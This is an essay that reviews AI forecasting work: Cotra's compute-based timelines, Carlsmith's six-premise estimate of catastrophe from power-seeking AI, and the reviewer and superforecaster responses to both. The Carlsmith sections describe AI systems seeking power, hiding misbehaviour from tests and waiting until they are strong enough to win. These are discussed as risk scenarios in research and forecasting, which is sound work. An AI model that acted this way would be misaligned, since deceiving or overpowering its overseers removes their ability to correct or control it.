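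These trends multiply together, so they are easiest to combine in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose AI needs 10³³ operations and developers can afford 10²³, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If they gain half an order of magnitude a year, they close the gap in 10 / 0.5 = 20 years. If they gain three quarters of an order of magnitude a year, they close it in 10 / 0.75, or about 13 years.

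Cotra's own figures work in much the same way. Her medium-horizon estimate of the training compute needed is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above what GPT-3 used. Each year, falling prices close about 0.12 orders of magnitude of that gap, rising spending 0.15 and better algorithms 0.12, for a total of 0.39. At that rate, the gap closes in about 29 years, around 2049.

The full model does this for every anchor, allows for uncertainty about how much computing each one implies, and takes a weighted average of the results. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, but thought someone could reasonably defend a median anywhere from 2040 to 2090, and a probability for 2036 anywhere from 2% to 45%. She also expected the model to overstate the chance in the next few years, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation,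 and to understate it in the long run, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

### The commissioned reviews

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists seven reviewers, one of them anonymous. The others were Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto; Rohin Shah of DeepMind's safety team; Sam Bowman, then a visiting researcher at Anthropic; Jennifer Lin of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford; Julian Michael, a doctoral student; and Marius Hobbhahn, an independent AI safety researcher. The reviewers were well qualified to judge the machine learning, but Open Philanthropy had approached them, and some already worked on AI safety.

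Karnofsky says the reviewers argued most about horizon length, which he calls task type. Some thought Cotra was much too cautious, because they expected the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, to break down into short ones that take little compute to train. If they were right, the short-horizon anchor should get most of the weight, and the simplified date would move from 2049 to 2043.

Karnofsky came to agree with the reviewers, and wrote that the treatment of task type was "definitely erring in a conservative direction". He still kept his own dates close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the side of caution. Caution is defensible when a model is this new, but as a result his published dates included a safety margin, and readers couldn't tell how large it was.

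*Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* raises a more basic doubt, giving reasons to think that the AI designs of 2022 might not reach human-level ability however much computing power they get. Lin also points out that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that contains a good one and is small enough to search. Evolution found a good design, but matching the computing it used doesn't help someone who doesn't know where to search. Lin's review won a prize in a contest for criticism. One reader, commenting on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, called her review important but disagreed with it, and admitted to not knowing how to respond.

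The economist David Roodman had objected even earlier, in April 2020, to the way Cotra combined her anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post from September 2022, quotes his summary. The anchors all estimate the same quantity and contradict one another, he argued, so averaging them throws away the information that they ought to agree. Suppose one anchor says 10³² and another 10³⁸, each give or take one factor of ten. Averaging the two curves leaves two humps with almost nothing in between. The standard way to combine two uncertain measurements is to multiply the curves and rescale the result. For two bell curves, that gives a single one centred on

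μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres and σ₁ and σ₂ the widths. With equal widths the answer is 10³⁵, which both anchors make very unlikely.

Readers replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, not measurements of one thing, so multiplying them can favour a middle answer that is unlikely under any of them. They are right, but Roodman offered the mathematics mainly as a reason to ask how such large disagreements could be reconciled, and that advice is sounder. He favoured a single framework with two levels, one for the learning that a brain or network does and one for the search, by evolution or by researchers, for a good design.

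Another weakness of commissioned review is that whoever commissions it also decides what to do with the answers. Karnofsky wrote that his broader view, that this could be the most important century in history, had survived the reviews of Cotra's report and its companions, and that he now believed it more strongly. Yet Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who reviewed the companion report on explosive economic growth, had put the chance of such growth at practically zero. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly, but argued that none had shown a report to contradict a clear expert consensus. That is a low bar, because he also says that no field of experts exists on the subject.

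### Whether brains can tell us anything

The best-known outside critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be disastrous. Scott Alexander described the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that evolution and engineers may reach intelligence by such different routes that we can't use the amount of computing in one to estimate how much the other will need. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920.

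He also complained that earlier biological comparisons had failed, and that forecasts tend to put advanced AI about thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's Law. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fits that pattern exactly. His other complaint was that a long, careful document full of alternative calculations makes readers trust a method more than it deserves, however many caveats it contains.

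Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he used the model as one tool for thinking about dates, and that the comparison with failed predecessors did little to undermine it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had named and defended a narrower use. He argued that training one enormous model by trial and error is about the crudest route to advanced AI, so if even that becomes affordable this century, cleverer methods should produce it sooner.

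This is a good reply to the charge that the anchors are imprecise, because a limit can be useful without being precise. But it supports a claim like "probably this century" much better than it supports a median of 2050, and people did use the median. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that the organisation's timelines were badly wrong. Someone who had known Open Philanthropy well at the time replied that its view around 2020 was a median of roughly thirty years, and that Cotra's was the only one of its published reports to give that figure.

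The limit also has to be high enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra counted the computing in animals' brains but not the computing needed to simulate their environment, which could be many orders of magnitude greater. Cotra had considered this and wrote that running a video game takes about as much computing as running the AI that plays it. She saw no reason for the computing needs of environments to grow faster than those of the systems learning in them. That is reasonable for games, but games are much simpler than natural environments.

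Cotra's estimate of the computation done by animal brains has held up better. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a self-described draft, calculates upper limits from the calories animals consumed and the energy their brains used. These limits are within a factor of five of Cotra's figure. The agreement doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection, because he doubted that the number was relevant, however accurate it was.

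### The assumption that failed

By 2022 Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040, which two years earlier she had thought was the earliest median anyone could plausibly defend. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a successor model that allows for AI speeding up AI research. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

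In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, which had originally put the full automation of the economy at around 2040. The date moved to late 2034 when he used Epoch AI's measurements of growth in computing and algorithms, and to about 2030 when he also added his own estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. Alexander drew on that work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending and the price of computing, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their serious error was about algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to become roughly 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, so efficiency tripled annually.

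She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error, counted in factors of ten.

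The study accounts for the rest. It measured progress on matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task where researchers had already made the obvious improvements. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Even the fastest trend Cotra cited, a halving every 13 months in a branch of mathematical optimisation, implies only about 90% improvement a year. Checking her claim against its source would have confirmed that she reported the study correctly, so a critic needed to question whether these were the right tasks to measure.

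The simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Each row starts from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Assumptions | Factors of ten to close | Gained per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with a medium horizon | 11.5 | 0.39 | 2049 |
| The same, with a short horizon | 9 | 0.39 | 2043 |
| Medium horizon, algorithms tripling yearly | 11.5 | 0.75 | 2035 |
| Medium horizon, all trends as measured | 11.5 | 1.03 | 2031 |

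Reviewers argued most about horizon length, which changed the forecast by about six years, compared with about fourteen for algorithmic progress. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if the correction includes her limit on total progress as well as the annual rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped algorithmic improvement at about a thousandfold by 2100. At the measured rate, algorithms would reach that cap in a little over six years, and if they then stopped improving, the date in the table would be about 2051.

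Alexander's essay contains a slip. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI's effective computing (physical computing multiplied by the gains from algorithms) to grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times. But the essay also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing, and Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, so her forecast was probably further below the actual growth than the essay suggests.

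The argument about horizon length is still open. Alexander compares Cotra's ranges with tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and concludes that a horizon of seconds is too short and one of years is probably too long. But Cotra's horizon length is how long a model waits for useful feedback in training, which METR's tests don't measure. An AI system that learned from quick feedback might well complete long tasks, as the reviewers who called her too cautious had expected.

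All these results measure the accuracy of the model's inputs. Nobody can check its predicted date yet, because AI has not raised world economic growth to anything like 20% a year. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because most people who follow the subject now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but their forecasts could also be wrong.

### Who noticed, and what helped them

Cotra herself had come closest to pointing out the problem. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote in her report, adding that she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components. She also wrote that there was a lot of room for judgment and that many readers would want a different figure.

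The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took up the warning. His main argument was that the model simply assumes Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, will continue, and that its many anchors make it hard to see how much depends on this. He also quoted Cotra's admission in passing and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. He was wrong about which assumption would fail, but right that one or two numbers largely determined the result and that she had researched at least one of them very little.

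Hobbhahn, one of the seven reviewers, went further and correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also called the model overconfident because it treats quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. Using ranges instead would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as Crox's 2030. Ranges might also have shown which quantities mattered most, and so where reviewers should spend their time.

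Yudkowsky had also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. He thought that either current methods would succeed early or researchers would invent something better, and so far the first looks more likely. But no new approach has overturned the model's calculation, and computing power has remained a good guide to progress. A critic who fully adopted his view would have discarded a model that needed a better estimate of algorithmic progress and a higher limit on it.

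The reviewers found real weaknesses in the treatment of task type, the averaging and the supposed upper limit. They seem to have paid much less attention to algorithmic progress, perhaps because a growth rate from a published study looks safer than a guess about the combined computing power of all the worms that have ever lived. Because Cotra had written down each assumption separately, Crox could replace the wrong ones and recalculate the date. Nobody can do that with a survey answer of 2047, because the researchers who gave it didn't have to say how fast they expected algorithms to improve.

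## How Carlsmith split one forecast into six premises

Cotra's model estimated when powerful AI might arrive. Joe Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy colleague whose estimate of the brain's computing power she had used, asked whether such AI would lead to disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised that figure to more than 10%.

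Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% matches the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but it covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, and only until 2070, so he was somewhat more worried than the typical researcher. His revision widened the gap. His forecast is a good test of decomposition because he gave a separate probability for each of six premises, so reviewers could say exactly where they disagreed.

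### From capable machines to a permanent loss of power

Money, computers and influence are useful for nearly any goal, so an AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It would make a badly designed AI system different from other dangerous technology, because a capable system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to fix the problem. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith notes, but it isn't trying to defeat the people who are cleaning it up.

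Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain by holding power over people.

The table puts Carlsmith's premises in plain words. He estimated each probability assuming that all the premises above it are true, and the last column shows the running product of the probabilities.

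| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
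| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that greatly reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Both extinction and survival without any say in the future would qualify.

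The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires that a dangerous system look good enough for somebody to use. Ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems unless they pretend to be better behaved than they are, and he is unsure how common such deception would be.

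Disempowerment requires the failures to grow past the point where people can stop them. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far from losing control of the world. Serious accidents might also lead governments to ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But cautious developers may lose out to reckless ones, and a system with long-term goals might behave well for years because it isn't yet strong enough to win.

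Carlsmith argues much less for some of the other numbers. His 65% for timelines draws on Open Philanthropy's investigations and on expert opinion, so any mistake in those investigations carries over into his total. He doesn't defend the figure in the report and invites readers to substitute their own. He also admits he hasn't thought very much about the catastrophe premise.

### How far the total can move

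Someone could agree with Carlsmith to within ten percentage points on every premise and still reach a very different total, because the probabilities are multiplied. Adding ten points to each premise (only five to catastrophe, which can't go above 100%) raises the total from 5.1% to 12.7%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%.

Carlsmith did a similar test with what he considered low and high estimates for the premises, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. So the 5% is best read as "a few per cent, perhaps a good deal more".

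Raising one premise at a time to 100% shows which ones affect Carlsmith's total most. The total would rise to only 6.4% with incentives at 100% and 7.9% with timelines, but to 12.8% with either alignment difficulty or disempowerment.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty that APS systems will arrive would leave the total below 8% if the other premises kept their original figures. He must also have become more pessimistic about another premise, or have allowed more for routes to disaster outside the six. Readers can't tell which, so the revised forecast is harder to check than the original.

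### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them agreed to make their comments public. Its instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers for only "a loose sense" of how likely each claim seemed and offered the author's help by email or phone.

Four of the reviewers were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were known for forecasting AI progress, and Ben Garfinkel, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares were known for work on AI risk or safety. The others were an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team, an anonymous academic computer scientist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became a researcher at OpenAI. The table leaves out Soares, who merged several premises and put the risk above 77%.

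| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Original report* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
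| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
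| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The median of all twelve totals is about 3%, not far from the original 5%, but they spread across almost the whole range from zero to one. In relative terms the reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty, from 0.1% to 80%, and about disempowerment, from well under 1% to 95%. Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist account for the very low figures. Among the others, timelines are just as contentious, running from 10% to 90%. (The computer scientist's tiny figure for catastrophe may come from misreading the premise, since nearly everyone else thought that a permanent loss of power would probably be a catastrophe.)

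Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2% but agree about very little, which a survey that collected only totals would not have shown. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, partly because he suspects that people will have to understand an AI system's goals before they can build it. The engineer thinks they will very likely be built by then but expects early accidents to teach people how to prevent serious ones. If someone announced a working APS system tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply only 2.5%.

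The reasons behind the disempowerment figures also differ sharply. Aschenbrenner thought people would usually be able to correct a misbehaving system, because there would be many rival developers, better cybersecurity and help from other AI systems. He added that any systems they failed to correct would probably have goals only slightly different from ours. Kokotajlo saw many ways a useful warning might never come, and expected society to respond badly if one did. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between well-behaved and misbehaving systems, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

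### Superforecasters on the same six premises

The reviewers were mostly people who already had a professional interest in AI risk. Open Philanthropy therefore also hired Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, for $231,000. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave probabilities for the six premises in September 2022 while working alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. The final figures are the medians of everyone's most recent answers as of May 2023.

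| Premise | Original report | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about how well the world would cope with APS systems. Multiplying the probabilities for the first three premises (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty) gives 42% with the superforecasters' final medians and 21% with Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying the other three gives 0.5% with theirs and 25% with his. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that people would want APS systems and find it hard to make them safe, but much less likely that the systems would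 do enormous damage, and less likely still that the damage would end in a permanent loss of control.

Part of the gap comes from the catastrophe premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and Carlsmith gave 95%. As Carlsmith pointed out, whether a permanent takeover by machines would be a disaster is largely an ethical question. A good record on geopolitical forecasts is little help in answering it. Without that premise, his figures give 5.4% for permanent disempowerment and the superforecasters' medians give about 0.5%, still a tenfold difference.

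Multiplying the superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their median overall forecast was 1%. The two differ because the median for each premise can come from a different person. The overall median rose between the two rounds, even though the medians for the last three premises fell. New people had joined by the second round, so the rise doesn't show that discussion made anyone more worried.

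Individual answers varied nearly as much as the reviewers'. Five of the original 21 put the overall risk at 5% or more, while others gave figures that rounded to zero. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the variation, because the median for the ten AI experts was only about 0.15%. Unclear wording may explain some of it. One superforecaster gave separate answers for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and another gave an overall figure of "20% or around 0%".

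The superforecasters also answered some simpler questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it causes extinction or drastically reduces humanity's prospects by 2200. Multiplied together, these give a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070. That is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years. They also gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, since an APS system only has to excel at some powerful tasks, but Carlsmith questioned whether that justifies so large a gap.

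Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where they have less of a record. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower figures than his. These are reasonable grounds for not adopting their 1% outright. But he acknowledged that he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him, so to be consistent, he had to become less confident when they didn't.

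### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to forecasts built like this one years before Carlsmith published his. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Jeff Kaufman quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who multiplied the probabilities of six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, which Trump later won.

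There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

is always true. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people put into it. They tend to judge each stage by what they believe today, when they ought to imagine how their beliefs would have changed after seeing all the earlier stages happen. They also avoid extreme probabilities and overlook other routes to the same result.

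An invented example shows how large an error the first mistake can cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of three stages towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, each stage then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%, which is almost three times as high. Reaching the first stage is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance of the second stage rises to 82%. If the second stage also happens, the chance of the third is 89%.

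In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from splitting the forecast into six premises. He argues that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain gives about 50% to each stage, so six stages produce about 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He restated the argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence in his favour, as he admits, because he was used to thinking about six premises and had deliberately kept the versions consistent.

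The reviewers' own numbers give a rough idea of how much the multiple-stage fallacy might lower a forecast. Soares gave 77% with three premises, then 69% with all six. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The shorter or overall version gives odds that are higher by a factor of about 1.5 for Soares and 2.4 for Kokotajlo. Going from Carlsmith's 5% to Soares's 77% multiplies the odds by about 60. If these two reviewers are typical, the fallacy could explain why Carlsmith first said 5% instead of 10%, but most of his disagreement with Soares must be about AI.

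Some superforecasters showed much larger gaps. Most gave an overall figure equal to the product of their six answers, but one gave 15% overall when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when it was 0.007%. These two may have missed what "conditional on" meant in the later questions, which would be an example of the mistake Yudkowsky described.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had listed conditions that must all hold for disaster and treated survival as whatever is left over. Someone could equally well list what survival requires, which might be at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy, and a research culture that takes it seriously. At 50%, 75% and 60% (figures Soares uses only as an illustration), these give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a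 catastrophe and gives too little attention to how they would reach a state where one is very unlikely.

Multiplication therefore makes any outcome look less likely when a person writes it as a chain. A long list of alternatives has the opposite effect. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens, so slightly overestimating each route can make the total far too high.

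In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some predictions really do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, a forecaster should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. The skill is in finding how many parts a question actually has. Carlsmith added that if a hidden common cause connects several premises, a good forecaster makes that cause a separate premise. This is the right remedy, but none of his own six premises states such a cause.

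Carlsmith's case was stronger on whether his list missed other routes to an AI takeover. Nearly any scenario in which AI systems take over includes huge damage and a permanent loss of human power, so few fall outside his list. He had already suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity. Levinstein suggested that people might hand over power voluntarily, which fits the list less well because it could happen without a trillion dollars of damage first.

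Carlsmith conceded most on the connection between high-impact failures and disempowerment. Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so a survivable warning was unlikely, and he expected society to waste any warning it got. He wrote that even after Covid-19 cost ten trillion dollars, governments hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, and said he had been considering changing the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link. But he pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked a strong reaction even though they were much smaller disasters. Someone confident that a serious AI accident would change what governments and companies do could accept most of the earlier premises and still reject Soares's conclusion.

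### When a clear argument hides a weak step

Sceptics can make the opposite complaint about decomposition. Six sensible-looking steps make the story easier to imagine, and a reader may mistake that for evidence that it will happen. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI, and that he had tried to allow for this in his numbers.

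In his review, Thorstad wanted a more positive case for instrumental convergence, which is central to the argument, and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. He returns to the subject in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, where he describes the fear that AI will seek power as one leading ground for concern and questions mathematical results that people use to support that fear. Garfinkel was also sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it.

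Splitting a forecast into premises doesn't guarantee that its most doubtful assumption gets its own probability. Carlsmith discusses instrumental convergence at length, but it isn't one of his six premises. This is a real weakness in the decomposition because instrumental convergence affects both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, so someone who thinks it's 20% likely to be true can't express that by changing a single number.

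Carlsmith answers that using fewer premises, or guessing the total directly, would hide such assumptions even more. He thought splitting the argument further could be valuable but didn't attempt it. He also told Soares that he gave some weight to the possibility that thinking of AI systems as rational agents is "misguided somehow". That doubt presumably lowers some of his six probabilities, though readers can't see by how much.

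Thorstad's own figures are harder to defend than his criticism. The lack of a good argument for alignment difficulty is a reason to be unsure about it, but giving it a 0.1% chance means being 99.9% sure that it's false, which also needs support. His total leaves almost no room for error. If he allowed a 1% chance that Carlsmith's figures were right rather than his, his estimate would rise about 2,500-fold, from 0.00002% to about 0.05%.

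### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

Researchers can score a forecast's accuracy only once they know how the question turned out. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In an experiment with language models as forecasters, splitting questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, a small but statistically significant difference.

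Kaufman gives a more practical example from business, where companies often estimate sales by working out what share of people will pass each step on the way to a purchase. He reports, without giving figures, that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. Sales are easier to forecast this way than an AI catastrophe, because a company can measure each step on thousands of customers and soon finds out whether the total was right.

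Kaufman also describes how he tried to avoid bias in his own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing a person after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier stages had gone well, though he agreed that it's hard to imagine this fully. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected that. He had also decided before he began how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, which made it harder to adjust the stages afterwards to get the answer he wanted.

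Decomposition can also help people find better questions, even when nobody can yet score the answers. In one experiment, researchers interviewed experts to find events whose outcomes would most change forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated that risk both if each event happened and if it didn't. The interview questions that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Informativeness was based on how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, not on whether they would become more accurate, and eight people is a very small group.

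Splitting a question is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when every step is necessary and good data exist for each. Carlsmith's steps mostly meet the first condition, but there is no record of past APS systems from which to estimate how often they fail or how often people regain control. That leaves little reason to trust his 5% more than a careful direct guess. The six separate numbers have been more useful than their product, because they showed that superforecasters who put the risk at 1% were more worried than he was about whether anyone could make such systems safe.

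## Two structured debates between worried and sceptical forecasters

The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's six premises argued mainly with one another, but the Forecasting Research Institute has twice had superforecasters debate people who are more worried about AI. It ran a large tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and followed up in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive debate about AI alone. At the end of the second debate, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe more than 150 times higher than the median sceptic did.

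### A tournament about events nobody can check yet

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on particular threats, such as AI, nuclear war or disease, and 80 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, where they compared reasons and revised their answers. The organisers offered financial rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that helped others forecast better, so everyone had a reason to persuade the others with good arguments.

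The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but predicts that the median superforecaster will say 0.5%. If that median turns out to be 0.4%, the forecaster scores well, whether or not AI later causes extinction.

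The idea is that the best way to predict what many careful people will conclude is to study the same evidence carefully. People who score well on this measure also tend to do better on short-range questions, which gives the idea some support. But the measure rewards people for knowing what a crowd believes, whether or not the crowd is right. To score well, someone with an unusual and correct insight about AI would have to set it aside and predict that most people would miss it. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their high scores are poor evidence for the lower number, because the scores don't depend on what AI does.

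Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

| AI causes, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone. This is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The difference is not large, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

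Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a related survey, the superforecasters put extinction from AI at about 0.2%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Even the 1% is well below the experts' 3%, which doesn't assume that AGI arrives. The superforecasters didn't consider the risk negligible, though. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

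Participants wrote millions of words over several months, yet neither group persuaded the other much.

### Why the tournament changed so few minds

Some participants blamed the quality of the debate. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread people too thinly across 59 questions. He thought most of the attention should have gone to a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it. Another participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and someone else remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

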